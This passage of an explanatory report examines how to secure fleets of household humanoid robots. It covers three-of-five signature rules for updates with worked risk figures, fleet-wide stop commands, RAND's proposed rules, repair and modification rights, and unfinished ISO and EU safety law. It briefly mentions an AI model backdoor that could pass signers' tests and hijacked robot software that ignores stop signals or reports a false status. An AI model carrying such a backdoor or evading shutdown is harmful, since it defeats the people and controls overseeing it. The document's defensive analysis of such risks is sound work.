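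These protections also don't cover changes on the maker's servers. If the AI model runs in a data centre, someone there can alter its instructions without sending the robot an update, much as Azdoufal altered the Eiliko robot's memory. Dividing control over updates therefore works best when the model runs on the robot.

### Separate platforms and separate parts

As calculated earlier, splitting robots among independent platforms helps only if an attacker needs more robots than one platform has, and parts shared between platforms can undo the benefit. Makers can also divide control inside a single robot. One company could supply the AI model that plans the chores and another could supply the chip that limits the motors, so an attacker would have to compromise both. The robot would cost more to design, and the two companies might blame each other after an accident. Competing humanoid makers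 already exist, but no household robot is known to have an independently supplied safety chip.

### Updates that need several signatures

Makers could build robots that install an update only if at least three of five recognised signers approve it, so that one stolen signing key would not be enough to reprogram a fleet. The signers might be the maker, a testing laboratory, a security company, a consumer group and a regulator.

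If each of five signers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three signers from five. Adding the chances for four and five gives about a 0.12% chance that at least three are compromised, compared with 5% for a single signer.

Signers can also be unavailable when the maker needs to send an urgent fix. If each is independently unavailable 10% of the time, at least three are unavailable at once 0.9% of the time, which blocks the fix. The table compares other rules.

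| Signatures needed | Chance per year that attackers can approve an update | Chance that an urgent fix is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The only signer | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signers to approve an update would let through fewer malicious updates and block fewer urgent fixes than relying on a single signer. Requiring all five makes malicious updates extremely unlikely but would block two in five urgent fixes.

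The 0.12% figure also holds only if signers replace their keys each year. If thieves can keep stolen keys without being detected, each signer's chance of compromise rises to about 23% over five years, and the chance that attackers hold at least three keys rises to 8%. With new keys every year, the five-year risk is 0.6%.

If the signers take two days to review a fix for a million robots, the delay adds two million robot-days of exposure, about 8% of the first-year total in the earlier automatic-update example. If they instead approve whatever the maker sends, the rule protects against stolen keys but not against a corrupt maker. Signers can check ordinary code by building the update themselves and confirming that the result is identical, but they can't check an AI model this way. A backdoor like the one in the Binghamton experiment could pass their tests.

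Multi-signature approval is established outside robotics. Cryptocurrency owners use it to protect shared funds, and The Update Framework, an open-source design for delivering software, supports it. For household robots, it appears to have been proposed but not implemented.

### One government, five signers

The calculation no longer holds if something can compromise several signers at once. Suppose all five are in one country, and there is a 1% chance each year that its government orders them to approve a malicious update and they obey. The total risk rises from 0.12% to 1.1%, nearly all of it from the government. Adding signers in the same country wouldn't reduce the risk from the government.

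Spreading the signers across countries would reduce the risk. If the government can command only two of the five, it needs at least one of the other three to be compromised already, and the chance of that is 14%. The total risk is then about 0.26%. If no country has more than two signers, no single government could block a fix either, as long as the other three signers were available.

Rival governments could still cooperate, and the five signers might all store their keys on the same faulty device. A government that controls the factory could bypass the signers by having the maker build robots that accept a secret sixth key. An independent inspector would have to take apart a random sample of robots to check for one.

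### Who may stop the robots

A command to stop should need fewer approvals than a command to act, because a stop command is much harder to abuse. In an emergency, collecting three signatures could also use up the few minutes in which stopping the robots would save lives.

If any one of five organisations can stop the fleet, the chance that all five are unavailable is 1 in 100,000. But each organisation also gives attackers another way in. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

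In the earlier example of a flaw discovered at night, stopping the robots killed ten people who needed them for care. If every compromise led to one such stop, the one-of-five rule would cause an average of 2.3 deaths a year. Requiring two organisations to agree would reduce that to about 0.2.

But the second approval takes time. If a mass attack happens once a century and the delay lets the robots kill 200 more people, that adds two deaths a year on average, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. Two approvals are better if attacks are rarer or the second organisation answers quickly.

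A compromise is to let any one organisation stop the robots for 15 minutes but require a second organisation to extend the stop. Robots could also lower anyone they are lifting before they stop, and alert a carer. These measures would prevent many of the deaths from wrongful stops without slowing the response to an attack. An attacker who held one organisation's key might send a new 15-minute stop each time the last one expired, so the robots would need to refuse repeated stops from the same source.

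Hijacked software could also ignore the stop command. A reliable stop would need its own radio receiver and a circuit that cuts power to the motors. But the safest way to stop a robot holding a patient is to have it lower them gently, which requires working software that a hijacked robot may not have.

Makers could design the stop command to work only on a whole model or region, so that a ruler couldn't stop only opponents' robots. But then every false alarm would affect more people who need care. Ingold notes that no US agency has full authority over home robots, so it is unclear which public body would share this power. Factories already use wireless emergency stops for nearby machines, but an independently held stop for a whole fleet of household robots remains a proposal.

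### RAND's proposed rules

Vermeer and colleagues warned in a RAND paper that one software update could turn millions of robots against people, and they also proposed rules to prevent this. The table lists their main ideas and the weaknesses each would have in a home.

| Proposed rule | What it would help prevent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robots receive updates only at authorised wired charging stations | Hijacking by radio, and updates in the middle of a task | A stolen signing key also works through a cable |
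| Robots accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers | Bluetooth and Wi-Fi attacks | Attackers will target the authorised channel |
| Authorised people can take over a robot through an encrypted link | A faulty robot that nobody can steer to safety | Whoever steals this access can command the robots |
| Robots obey transmitters that tell them to keep away | Collisions, and robots entering places such as oil refineries | Hijacked software can ignore the signal |
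| Robots have safe shutdown modes | A faulty robot that stops in a dangerous place | The software has to be working |
| Robots broadcast their location and status | People being unsure whether an approaching robot is harmless | A hijacked robot can send a false status |
| Robot controllers contain no AGI | A highly capable AI acting through a body | Regulators would struggle to define and detect AGI |

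The wired-update rule would cause little delay for a robot like NEO. It plugs itself in after about four hours of use, so an urgent fix would usually arrive within hours. But if the charging station downloads updates from the maker's server, the maker keeps central control. The override link is a bigger problem because it creates the kind of remote command that the several-signature rule is meant to restrict.

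Vermeer and colleagues also propose that robots have only the features their jobs require, a principle that cybersecurity experts call least functionality. A robot that only carries laundry doesn't need hands that can use a knife, and makers would have to justify each extra ability. This conflicts with the main selling point of a humanoid, that one machine can do many chores.

They would apply the principle to computing power too, since a robot without a powerful onboard computer can't run a large AGI model by itself. But such a robot depends more on a data centre, and its owner is less able to run an independent model. Limiting onboard computing power to make each robot less dangerous could therefore concentrate control over all of them.

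Vermeer and colleagues are sceptical of broad bans. People would first have to agree that the danger outweighs the economic benefits, and inspectors would struggle to check so many robots. Malicious builders would ignore the law, and legitimate companies might follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues therefore prefer restrictions based on where a robot works and what it can do. They would allow specialised robots in most homes and offices but not in military command centres, and would ban the sale of armed, AGI-driven robots to civilians.

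### The right to inspect, repair and modify

RAND's paper also recommends physical protection against tampering, so that malicious people can't disable a robot's safety features. The same protection can stop owners from discovering that the maker has left their robot open to attack.

Owners have a strong case for a right to inspect their robots, because Azdoufal and tokay0 found the DJI and Shark flaws by examining vacuums they owned. The law would need to protect people who test their own machines, but makers wouldn't have to let them test other people's.

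Owners most need to be able to get a robot repaired without its maker when the maker disappears or charges too much. The Machinery Regulation requires the machines it covers to have instructions that include the drawings and diagrams needed for maintenance and repair. Drawings won't help much if the robot's software rejects a new motor for lacking the maker's approval code. Letting independent workshops approve parts would solve this, though a careless workshop could fit a motor that exceeds the robot's force limit.

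The right to modify is harder to defend, because an owner who can remove a spying program can also remove a safety limit. But it lets families reject the maker's updates if the maker starts issuing bad ones. It also makes a hostile takeover of the maker less valuable, since some robots would no longer accept its software.

A button inside the robot's casing could let owners modify their own robots without giving attackers an easy way to modify them all. Anyone who wanted to install unapproved software would have to open the casing and hold the button down, which a worm can't do. Some phones and laptops already require their owners to confirm such a change in person. The chip that limits the motors would stay locked, so owners could inspect its code but not replace it.

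This arrangement still fails if thousands of people follow the same online guide and install the same compromised program. The limits on the motors are the only protection it gives people who live with a malicious owner.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, ordinary repairs don't count as a "substantial modification" if the machine still meets the safety requirements. A change the original maker didn't plan does count if it adds a hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires certain new protections. A company that makes such a change must reassess the machine's safety before selling it. Changes the maker planned don't count, but the maker's first risk assessment should cover planned software updates and the ways the machine's behaviour may evolve.

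### What standards and EU law require

Few safety standards fit a humanoid in a home. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots but is twelve years old. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still awaiting final approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

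Descriptions of the new edition differ. According to a catalogue summary, the ISO draft deals with force limits and collisions. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reported criticism from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, and said that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Both descriptions could be right if the draft tells makers to control force without setting a numerical limit.

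Other standards are further from completion or have a different purpose. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that must balance, but only in industrial settings. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from a supplier helping to write the standard, describes a three-year process that began in July 2025. The first international standard for legged robots, published around September 2026, measures how well they move and complete tasks, according to China.com.cn's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026). BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is a draft safety standard for household robots.

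Research has similar gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity or standards. A robot could therefore pass a good collision test and still be vulnerable to hijacking.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and addresses both dangers. It requires makers to prevent accidents from contact with moving parts, and INRS says they must also protect the software against deliberate corruption. But the regulation may not cover household robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and its introduction gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. It doesn't define "household appliance", so a maker could argue that a humanoid sold to do housework is one. That argument would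 be much weaker for a robot sold to a factory, and Le Fil Robotique notes that the same humanoid can face different standards depending on its use.

The rules for AI in machinery are also unfinished. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues complained that the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation overlapped confusingly. A law that took effect in July 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

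Until then, makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the existing safety rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never brakes, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A household robot sold in January 2027 could be 18 months old before the EU has finished its AI requirements for machinery, and those requirements may not apply to it.
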